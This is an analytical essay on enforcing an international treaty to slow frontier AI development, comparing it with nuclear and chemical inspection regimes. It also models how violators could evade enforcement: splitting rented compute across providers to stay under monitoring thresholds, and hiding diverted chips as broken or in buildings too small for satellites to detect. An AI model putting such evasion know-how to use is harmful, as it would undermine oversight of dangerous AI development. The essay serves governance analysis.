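The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, expects more chips to escape. Its estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that if China began competently diverting chips a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before accounting for later discovery, enough for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

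Plan A would deal with hidden projects by letting legal computing power grow while limiting progress in algorithms. A hidden project could copy a published algorithm but not a new data center, so its share of the world's computing power would shrink. MIRI cares about the absolute number of hidden chips, because it thinks a single superintelligence could be fatal no matter how many legal systems exist. Plan A makes more sense if the legal systems can stay ahead and help contain whatever the hidden project builds. Even then, the additional legal chips would be a risk. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls them "dry tinder" because a government could quickly use them for forbidden research if the agreement broke down.

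## Decide who can order a stop and what follows a violation

Suppose inspectors find 5,000 undeclared chips in an old factory. Somebody has to decide whether this breaks the rules, order the owner to stop, and act if the owner refuses. Regulators, courts and police can do this within one country. For enforcement between countries, several slowdown proposals rely on a treaty body, an organisation that governments set up to oversee an agreement.

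ASML can refuse to sell a chipmaking machine and a cloud provider can close an account, but a treaty body owns nothing that a violator needs. It can inspect only the places its members open to it, and its orders have force only if members cut off supplies, impose sanctions or send aircraft. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on its voting rules and on what its most powerful members do when a decision goes against them.

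### Nuclear, chemical and AI inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The MIRI draft would create an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. It would also create a technical body under the council to run the chip register and coordinate inspections.

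| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a violation | Board of 35 countries, by majority | Council of 41 countries, usually by two-thirds | United States and China, by consensus |
| Routine access | Declared nuclear sites, and more in countries that accept an extra protocol | Declared chemical sites | Declared data centers and fabs |
| Suspected sites | Special inspection, which a host can refuse in practice | Any member can demand entry unless three-quarters of the council object | Entry within 24 hours if both Council members approve, at most 20 times a year per country |
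| Vetoes | None on the board, five in the UN Security Council | None on the council, five in the UN Security Council | Both Council members |
| Penalties | Loss of technical help and membership rights, referral to the UN | Loss of membership rights, referral to the UN | More monitoring, surrender of chips, calls for sanctions or force |

The IAEA is weakest when it tries to inspect suspected sites. In 1993, after member states shared intelligence, it demanded to see two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board could only report this to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. The Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first bomb.

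The OPCW has a stronger formal right, because a host can't refuse a challenge inspection and must let inspectors in within about five days. But the treaty took effect in 1997, and by 2025 no member had demanded one. A government that makes an accusation and finds nothing is embarrassed, and it may reveal how it gathers intelligence. Punishment has also been slow. The Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah in March 2017, OPCW investigators publicly blamed it in 2020, and the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

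Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, while an inspection under the MIRI draft goes ahead only if both Council members, the United States and China, agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Council also needs consensus to find that anyone has broken the agreement, so either member could block a finding against itself.

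The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns, unfiltered. Each could then combine it with its own intelligence and reach its own verdict. All other countries would be in a much weaker position, because they would have no vote and would have to open a suspected site within a day.

The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year looks too low. In the earlier example of a country with 50,000 industrial buildings, almost 230 would show two suspicious signs, and inspecting them all at 20 a year would take more than eleven years. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a more useful kind of quota. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year without asking anyone's approval or accusing the other of anything. Those inspections covered only declared bases, but an AI treaty could allow the same kind of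 inspection at suspicious buildings.

Taiwan's disputed status is another difficulty. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A similar agreement could let inspectors into TSMC's plants.

### Iran, from discovery to air strikes

Iran's nuclear program went through nearly every response that a treaty can lead to.

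| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition group reveals a secret enrichment plant at Natanz | August 2002 | — |
| IAEA inspectors visit the plant | February 2003 | 6 months |
| The IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance | September 2005 | 2 years 7 months |
| The board reports Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | 4 months |
| First UN sanctions | December 2006 | 10 months |
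| Iran and six powers sign an agreement | July 2015 | 8 years 7 months |
| The United States withdraws from it | May 2018 | 2 years 10 months |
| The board again finds Iran in non-compliance | June 12, 2025 | 7 years 1 month |
| Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites | June 13, 2025 | 1 day |
| The United States joins in | June 22, 2025 | 9 days |

Most of the delay was political. The IAEA reported undeclared nuclear work in mid-2003, but its board waited two more years before finding Iran in non-compliance, while Britain, France and Germany negotiated and Iran suspended enrichment during the talks. Russia and China then delayed and softened the sanctions. Meanwhile, Iran went from running its first set of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in April 2006 to having about 19,000 installed by late 2013.

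The 2015 agreement cut the number of Iran's installed centrifuges to about 6,000 and lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

The air strikes damaged Iran's plants but left inspectors with less information. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and the agency could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. After a strike on a data center, the enforcer would have the same problem locating any surviving chips and copies of the model.

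An AI treaty couldn't work at the pace of the Iran nuclear case. In the time between the exposure of Natanz and the first finding of non-compliance, a developer could complete eleven 100-day training runs in a row.

Two parts of the 2015 agreement were much faster. A dispute over access to a suspected site could last no more than 24 days, and five of the eight participants could settle it, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block entry even by voting together. Under the second part, called "snapback", UN sanctions returned 30 days after a participant complained of a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China called the move illegal.

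Snapback would suit an AI treaty well. For example, the chips in large data centers could need a short-term licence that both the American and Chinese governments had to renew. Either government could then stop the computing by refusing to renew, and neither could use a veto to keep it running. Because this would also let each government shut down a large part of the other's economy, both would probably want to exempt hospitals, banks and other essential services before agreeing.

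### Chips, sanctions, sabotage and force

The mildest response to a violation is to stop supplying chips. If TSMC stopped packaging them, deliveries would end in about eight weeks. This would limit a country that wants more chips, and its government could easily restore the supply by complying. But it wouldn't affect chips the violator already has. Under the MIRI draft, the Council could order a member to hand those over, which works only if the member obeys.

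Economic sanctions put pressure on a whole country. They helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement, but that took more than eight years from the first UN sanctions. They have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Sanctions might deter a government that is still considering a violation, but they work far too slowly to interrupt a training run.

Sabotage works faster and lets the attacker deny responsibility. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer might recover sooner, because it can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. A saboteur also can't fully control the weapon, and Stuxnet spread to computers in many other countries.

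Force is the last resort. A large data center above ground would be easier to destroy than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, but a strike could kill people and start a war.

The MIRI draft would allow any member to use sabotage or force on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or about to start. The member should normally try trade restrictions, visa bans and the UN first. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its targets and the conditions for ending the attack, and take no territory. The Council reviews the attack afterwards. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation.

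That last promise is hard to believe. Neither the Chinese nor the American government is likely to accept a missile strike by the other on one of its data centers as treaty enforcement. The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but most international lawyers think that right requires an armed attack that has begun or is imminent.

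The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained a forbidden model on 290 H100s could therefore give a foreign government a legal argument for attacking the site. Bombing it would rarely be proportionate, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether it was.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival governments might also deter each other without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could bring lasting dominance, using cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centers. If every power knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this mutual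 assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already roughly describes the situation.

One proposal for keeping the arrangement stable is that governments say in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and show rivals enough of their projects to prevent an attack by mistake.

This idea has the great advantage that it needs no vote and no trust. Critics have found several weaknesses in it:

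- The trigger is vague. Nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion, but two governments can easily disagree about whether a training run threatens them.
- The attacker has to know about the project. Progress inside a hidden or well-guarded data center may go unnoticed until it is too late.
- Sabotage mostly buys time. A developer can store copies of the model elsewhere and divide the work among several sites, so that losing one only slows it down.
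- Two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's most valuable industry. If the threat isn't credible it deters nobody, and if it is, a false alarm could start a war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a government threatens to strike before its rival succeeds. A rival that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hide its project or hurry.

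A treaty would solve the first problem and help with the second, because a compute threshold is a much clearer trigger and inspectors would supply evidence. It would not fix the other two. Scher and colleagues regard deterrence as central to their draft treaty, and they wrote the threat of force into it so that nobody could misunderstand the threat, so the two approaches are more similar than they look.

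### Throttling as a bargaining tool

Economic pressure can also come before an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

The United States can slow China's AI industry by restricting its access to chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing power, and by pressing allies to do the same. Threatening these restrictions would work best if China valued the relief it would get for complying, so Washington would have to offer to loosen controls that many in Congress want to keep. It would also need to act soon, because the threat weakens as China builds up its own supply. The restrictions could make China fall further behind, but they couldn't by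 themselves keep it under a cap, because China already makes enough chips for a training run that would break the cap.

China can retaliate, for example by withholding the rare earth metals that many industries depend on. It may also see the threat as proof that Washington wants to keep it in second place, the fear that Salib says a deal has to overcome.

The United States tightened its chip export rules in November 2026, just before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The meeting went ahead and was friendly, so new controls don't automatically end talks, though this was a mild test. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still count the controls among the strains on the current truce between the two countries. Washington also hasn't offered to trade the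 controls for a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept them out of his September talks with Chinese officials about AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

### Whether a response can come in time

A response prevents the forbidden result only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

The next table shows how much computation a violator could finish during delays of different lengths, at 40 percent utilisation. Each delay begins after somebody notices the violation.

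| Delay | Length | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: entry after the Council approves | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MIRI draft: explanation by the accused, then entry | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Iran agreement: longest dispute over access | 24 days | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Iran agreement: snapback of sanctions | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
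| Iran: exposure to first UN sanctions | 4 years 4 months | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |

Under the MIRI draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. This is quick by diplomatic standards, but a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit within hours. The procedure can therefore stop such a run only after the breach, which again is soon enough only if models become dangerous well above the limit. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision, the step that took longest in Iran's case.

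A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves more time for diplomacy, but a government that seized a million H100s could reach it in 29 days. Snapback would take effect a day after that, and sanctions take much longer to do harm. Members therefore have to rely on measures that act directly on the chips to stop a large state, such as expiring licences, sabotage or force. They should also agree in advance what happens if a government expels inspectors, so that they don't have to negotiate a response while the chips are running.

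A government could also leave the agreement openly. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days in the chemical weapons treaty, and the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year. A country that leaves to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. As one remedy, Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. This would allow an almost immediate response, but a false alarm or a stolen code could permanently disable a country's AI chips.

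### Where diplomacy stands

No government is negotiating a treaty body with such powers. The nearest industry proposal comes from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as an IAEA for AI, a forum led by the United States that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. The IAEA can also withhold its technical help, but access to frontier models would probably matter more to most countries. The threat of losing access would work best on countries that depend on American AI and least on China, which has its own models and a huge home market. Certification also wouldn't slow AI development, because a certified company could continue at full speed.

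During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also haven't said who would answer a warning or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

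Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release, but ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they did not commit to slowing development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but gives no details. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the separate round of the dialogue planned for November took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described it as scheduled for that month.

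The US and Chinese governments differ most on whether other countries should have a say. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

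Chinese officials present their country as more open than the United States. In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a question about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and rejecting closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Her response was also a complaint about American chip policy, so it is little evidence of whether China would admit inspectors.

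玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives a more specific list. The article comes from an account linked to Chinese state television and cites people close to the talks. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what follows if one side fails to report. Finally, it suggests that more countries take part in the discussion. The demand for consequences goes further than anything Bessent has publicly described. But the list includes no cap on training and no inspections, so it would cover only a small part of what a slowdown needs.

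The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Its point on incidents overlaps with the Chinese list. But the G20 decides by consensus and has no inspectors, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. The compact could at best give a later treaty some agreed definitions.

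### Too much power in too few hands

A body strong enough to enforce a slowdown could also abuse its power. It would know where nearly all large chip clusters are, approve or refuse training runs, and track researchers. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would control it, and countries that did not join would lose the right to own large AI clusters. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limits or widen the ban on research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

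Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but they think the current course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it. A halt would give the public and governments time to decide who should hold such power. Scher and colleagues would also limit the risk of misuse by defining the body's authority narrowly, sharing control among several countries and requiring openness.

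Their reply is convincing to someone who thinks that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it. It is weaker for someone who expects slower progress, because a surveillance system would exist for decades to prevent something that might not have happened. They also compare the plan only with an unregulated race, not with a high cap and yearly inspections of the largest data centers, which would give the enforcer much less information about ordinary companies and researchers.

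The double veto prevents Washington or Beijing from using the body alone against the other, but it doesn't protect other countries from the two acting together. They could, for instance, refuse training runs to a competitor in Europe or India and claim safety as the reason. Giving other countries seats on the Council would make this harder, but if each new member also had a veto, the Council would be even less likely to order an inspection. Majority voting would avoid that problem, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

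The draft has no end date. It provides for a review every three years, but only the Council can change the terms, so the two governments that gain the most power would decide when to give that power up. If the agreement instead lapsed after, say, ten years unless most member countries renewed it, the Council would have to keep persuading the others that the danger was real. Violators could prepare for a known expiry date, so members would have to vote on renewal well before it.

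## Choose the enforcement point for each kind of violator

An enforcer has to match its measures to the violators it expects. A court order that would ruin a company would have little effect on a foreign government, and a criminal group has no data center to inspect. The entries in the next two tables are rough judgments.

| Violator | Money | Chips it can already use | Skills | Secrecy | Legal exposure |
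|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Billions of dollars a year | About a million H100-equivalents | Hundreds of leading specialists | Low, with thousands of staff and many suppliers | Very high |
| Smaller firm willing to relocate | $10 million to $1 billion | Hundreds to thousands, mostly rented | Dozens of specialists | Moderate | High until it moves |
| Criminal or ideological group | Up to about $50 million | Few or none | Usually its main shortage | High | Severe for members the police can identify |
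| Holdout state | Billions | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | Often has to recruit abroad | High | None at home, sanctions from abroad |
| Major power that signs and cheats | Practically unlimited | Millions | Thousands of specialists | Very high | None at home, and perhaps a veto over treaty penalties |

| Violator | What stops it first | Likeliest way past | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Licence, with fines and stop orders | Passing off forbidden training as permitted work | Inspectors in the data center, whistleblowers |
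| Smaller firm willing to relocate | Cloud provider's customer check | Renting in a country outside the agreement | Export controls on that country, penalties for staff who help |
| Criminal or ideological group | Cloud provider's customer check | Front companies that rent from several providers | Chip registry, police informants |
| Holdout state | Chip supply | Chips bought before the agreement, better algorithms | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
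| Major power that signs and cheats | Inspectors' chip counts | Chips it never declared | Foreign intelligence, licences that other governments must renew |

### Companies and small groups

A large frontier developer has the most to lose from breaking the law. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in early 2026. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would cost a company of that size $750 million. A court can also act against its managers and bank accounts.

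Such a developer's easiest way to cheat is to run the forbidden job among permitted ones, because the job would need so few of its chips that it wouldn't require secret hardware. A company with a million H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days using one chip in 3,400. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the developer rents its chips, its cloud provider has separate records of how much it used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use. Google owns its chips, so only an inspector could supply a second set of records.

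A smaller firm could move to a country without the rule, but cheap electricity is a poor reason to go. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper that models trade in AI computing between 85 countries, finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent. Hardware is the main cost, and its price is much the same everywhere. Finance, stable regulation and good political relations with customers matter more. The paper models countries that want to sell computing, so customers' distrust would matter less to a firm that trains AI models for itself, but the firm would still need investors and a host country with plenty of chips.

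That makes the Gulf states more likely refuges than poor countries with cheap power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says they are using energy and capital to attract developers. But they also need American chips, and the United States could make further sales conditional on enforcing the cap.

Criminal and ideological groups rarely have people who can train a large model, but such groups have acquired scientific skills before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited chemists, made the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A similar group today could use published training code and start from a public model.

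### What $50 million buys

Suppose such a group has $50 million and wants to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ceiling the Pause Button uses as an example. At 40 percent utilisation, the run takes 6.9 million H100-hours, or about 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. Prices for the newer B200 come from 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The purchase price is the 2025 figure from Scher and colleagues, and smugglers charge 1.5 to 2 times as much.

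| How the group gets its chips | Price | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rents H100s at the transaction price | $2.74 an hour | $19 million |
| Rents H100s at the advertised price | $3.53 an hour | $25 million |
| Rents B200s | $6.75 an hour | $19 million |
| Buys H100s | $31,000 each | $90 million |
| Buys smuggled H100s | $47,000–63,000 each | $136–181 million |

The group can therefore afford to rent the chips for the final run at least twice. If experiments bring the project's total computing to two to four times that of the final run, the bill rises to between $38 million and $76 million at the transaction price. A careful team could barely afford that, but a team that wasted many runs could not.

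Buying is slower but also possible. If the group spent all its money on H100s, it would get about 1,600 and need six months for the run. At smugglers' prices, it would get 800 to 1,070 and need nine to twelve months. It would also have to pay for a building, networking and power, and some of these purchases could attract attention.

Cost alone therefore won't stop this group, so the enforcer has to rely on the cloud providers' checks. The current chip shortage helps a little, because an unknown customer who wants 2,900 chips at once has to compete with established companies for them. SemiAnalysis describes a run on rental capacity, and 정 reports that H100 rents rose 22 percent in a month to $3.28 in early September.

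The group could avoid such a large order by renting about 725 chips from each of four providers and training across all of them. Splitting the run would increase the computation by about 30 percent and raise the cost to $25 million. Each provider would handle a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, which is below the half at which Egan and Heim's first warning comes. The providers would catch the group only if they also checked smaller customers or compared the beneficial owners of their accounts.

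With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same group would be harmless for now. Renting enough chips for that run would cost $1.9 billion.

### Can a coalition contain holdout states?

A holdout state is a country that refuses to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

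In an essay on this problem, MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country, provided that it controls chips, fabs and cloud computing. It would need the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and any other country with a very large number of AI chips. Its members would act in several ways:

- They would refuse to sell holdouts AI chips or the machines to make them. The holdouts' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete.
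- They would monitor their own data centers, which would also prevent holdouts from renting chips there for forbidden work.
- They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who stopped could get paid positions in safer research.
- They would offer new members access to supervised computing and help with costs, and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.
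- If a holdout still came close to building superintelligence, they would impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware.

This plan is persuasive for a country that starts with few chips, because building a modern chip industry is extremely hard. Even Huawei, with the Chinese state behind it, is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

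The plan is less convincing for a country that has already bought a lot of chips. Suppose a holdout has 1 percent of the 60 million H100-equivalents that companies are likely to own by the end of 2026. Those 600,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is above every cap in the four slowdown designs. As in a hidden project, better algorithms would more than make up for the chips that break. MIRI accepts that algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects this to take many years for a state with little computing power. A holdout with fewer researchers would progress more slowly, but it only has to reach a dangerous level of AI capability, not match the coalition's total computing power.

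MIRI's essay names several other weaknesses. A few emigrating experts could greatly strengthen a holdout's program, and a member could secretly move its research to the holdout country. Monitoring is most expensive when the coalition is small, which discourages small countries from joining early. Companies that face unregulated foreign competitors would lobby against membership. If a holdout rushed to build superintelligence and members doubted that anyone could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

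China's progress under American export controls is the closest real test, and the reports disagree. In September, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese labs were narrowing the gap through greater efficiency. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (distillation), though analysts thought this explained only part of the progress. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months, which is still only a delay.

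But most holdouts would be in a worse position than China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that about a million of these are rented in other countries. If the coalition's controls worked, a holdout without a chip industry would have neither domestic chips nor rented ones. It also couldn't learn from newer American models if American companies had stopped training them. China's experience is therefore stronger evidence that the coalition needs China as a member than that a coalition including China would fail.

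The nuclear comparison supports MIRI's case less than its essay suggests. The essay cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with a state that pursues a dangerous technology. Sabotage and sanctions slowed Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Other countries have survived that failure, but if MIRI is right that one superintelligence could kill everyone, a single failure to stop a state from building one would be fatal. A holdout with nuclear weapons could also deter strikes on its data centers.

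A coalition that included China could probably keep most countries from reaching 10²⁷ FLOP for several years, but it couldn't keep them from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, because almost any government can find $9 million for 290 H100s. The most avoidable risk is that countries stock up on chips before an agreement exists. Exporters could reduce this risk now by selling large clusters only with licences that expire, so that a buyer who later refused to join the agreement would lose the use of the chips.

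### A signatory that diverts 1 percent of its chips

A major power inside the agreement has more chips than any holdout and can disguise a diversion as routine maintenance. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, including smuggled chips. Huawei's production of 880,000 for the year brings the total to about 2.7 million. This total leaves out chips from other sources in 2026 and assumes that China would declare its smuggled chips.

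According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the country now has the same share of a world total of 60 million chips, it has about 45 million. That world total is plausible, because *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July, or 27 percent of the deployed total. This implies the equivalent of about 44 million H100s worldwide by mid-year, although some of the sites were still under construction.

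| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared H100-equivalents | 2.7 million | 45 million |
| 1 percent of them | 27,000 | 450,000 |
| Power needed | 27 MW | 450 MW |
| FLOP in 100 days | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 26 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 years | 64 days |

The same percentage has very different consequences in the two countries, so a treaty should limit the number of missing chips instead of their share. World computing capacity has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and the number of chips in the missing 1 percent would grow with it if production continued.

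Inspectors have a good chance of noticing such a diversion by sampling chips at random, as they can with records of declared work. If 1 percent of the registered chips are gone, asking to see 299 registered chips chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, provided the inspectors arrive before the host can bring chips back.

A careful government would therefore report the diverted chips as broken. Suppose a tenth of China's 2.7 million chips really fail in a year, and the government adds 27,000 diverted chips to the list of broken ones. If owners have to keep broken chips for inspection, about 9 percent of the listed chips would be missing, and 32 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

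Neither check can find chips that the government never declared, so hiding chips before the first count is safer for the government than diverting them later. It could also hide diverted chips from satellites fairly easily. If China split 27,000 chips among three buildings, each would hold 9,000, just under the size that satellites reliably detect, and the split would increase the computation needed by only about a quarter. The backups to these checks are intelligence from other governments and licences that expire unless those governments renew them.

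### When layers multiply protection

Layers of enforcement, like the clues in a search for hidden sites, multiply only if they are independent. If three checks catch a violation with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail, then

chance of escaping all three = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With an 80 percent chance of detection by each, a violator escapes all three only 0.8 percent of the time.

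Suppose the three checks are customs records, electricity records and inspections of data centers. A company would have to deceive three separate organisations. A government may control all three, because it runs the customs service, can give orders to the power companies, and decides which doors the inspectors may open. If there is a 30 percent chance that it makes all of them fail together, the chance of escape is

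0.3 + 0.7 × 0.008 ≈ 31 percent

A fourth check under the same government's control, also 80 percent reliable, would reduce this only to about 30 percent. A check run from outside the country that caught only half of all violations would reduce it to 15 percent. Against a state, a mediocre check that the state can't influence is therefore more useful than an excellent one that it can.

The search methods that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ in how much cooperation they need from the country being searched. Any country can use satellites without permission, but aircraft need access to the other country's airspace, and checks of electricity use need help from its power companies. An enforcer can use all three methods against a firm at home, but might have only satellites against a hostile government.

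Trade records are a better check because the importing and exporting countries each keep their own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. To hide such a gap, a government would have to falsify its records to match the other country's or persuade the other country to help. A treaty body should therefore collect sales and customs records from both ends of every shipment.

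Small violators can also benefit when several providers' checks fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four cloud providers in the $50 million case has a 50 percent chance of recognising a front company. If the providers investigate independently, the group gets past all four about 6 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same false entry in a company register, it gets past all four 50 percent of the time.

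### How falling compute needs change the table

The classification depends on how much hardware a dangerous model requires, and that amount falls as algorithms improve. The next table tracks a capability that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the hardware rental price stays at $2.74 an hour.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost | Who can newly afford it |
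|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $1.9 billion | Large developers, major powers, rich holdout states |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $210 million | Well-funded smaller firms, many more states |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | $23 million | A group with $50 million |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 400 | $2.6 million | Ordinary companies, small groups |
| 9 | 5 × 10²² | 15 | $100,000 | Many individuals |

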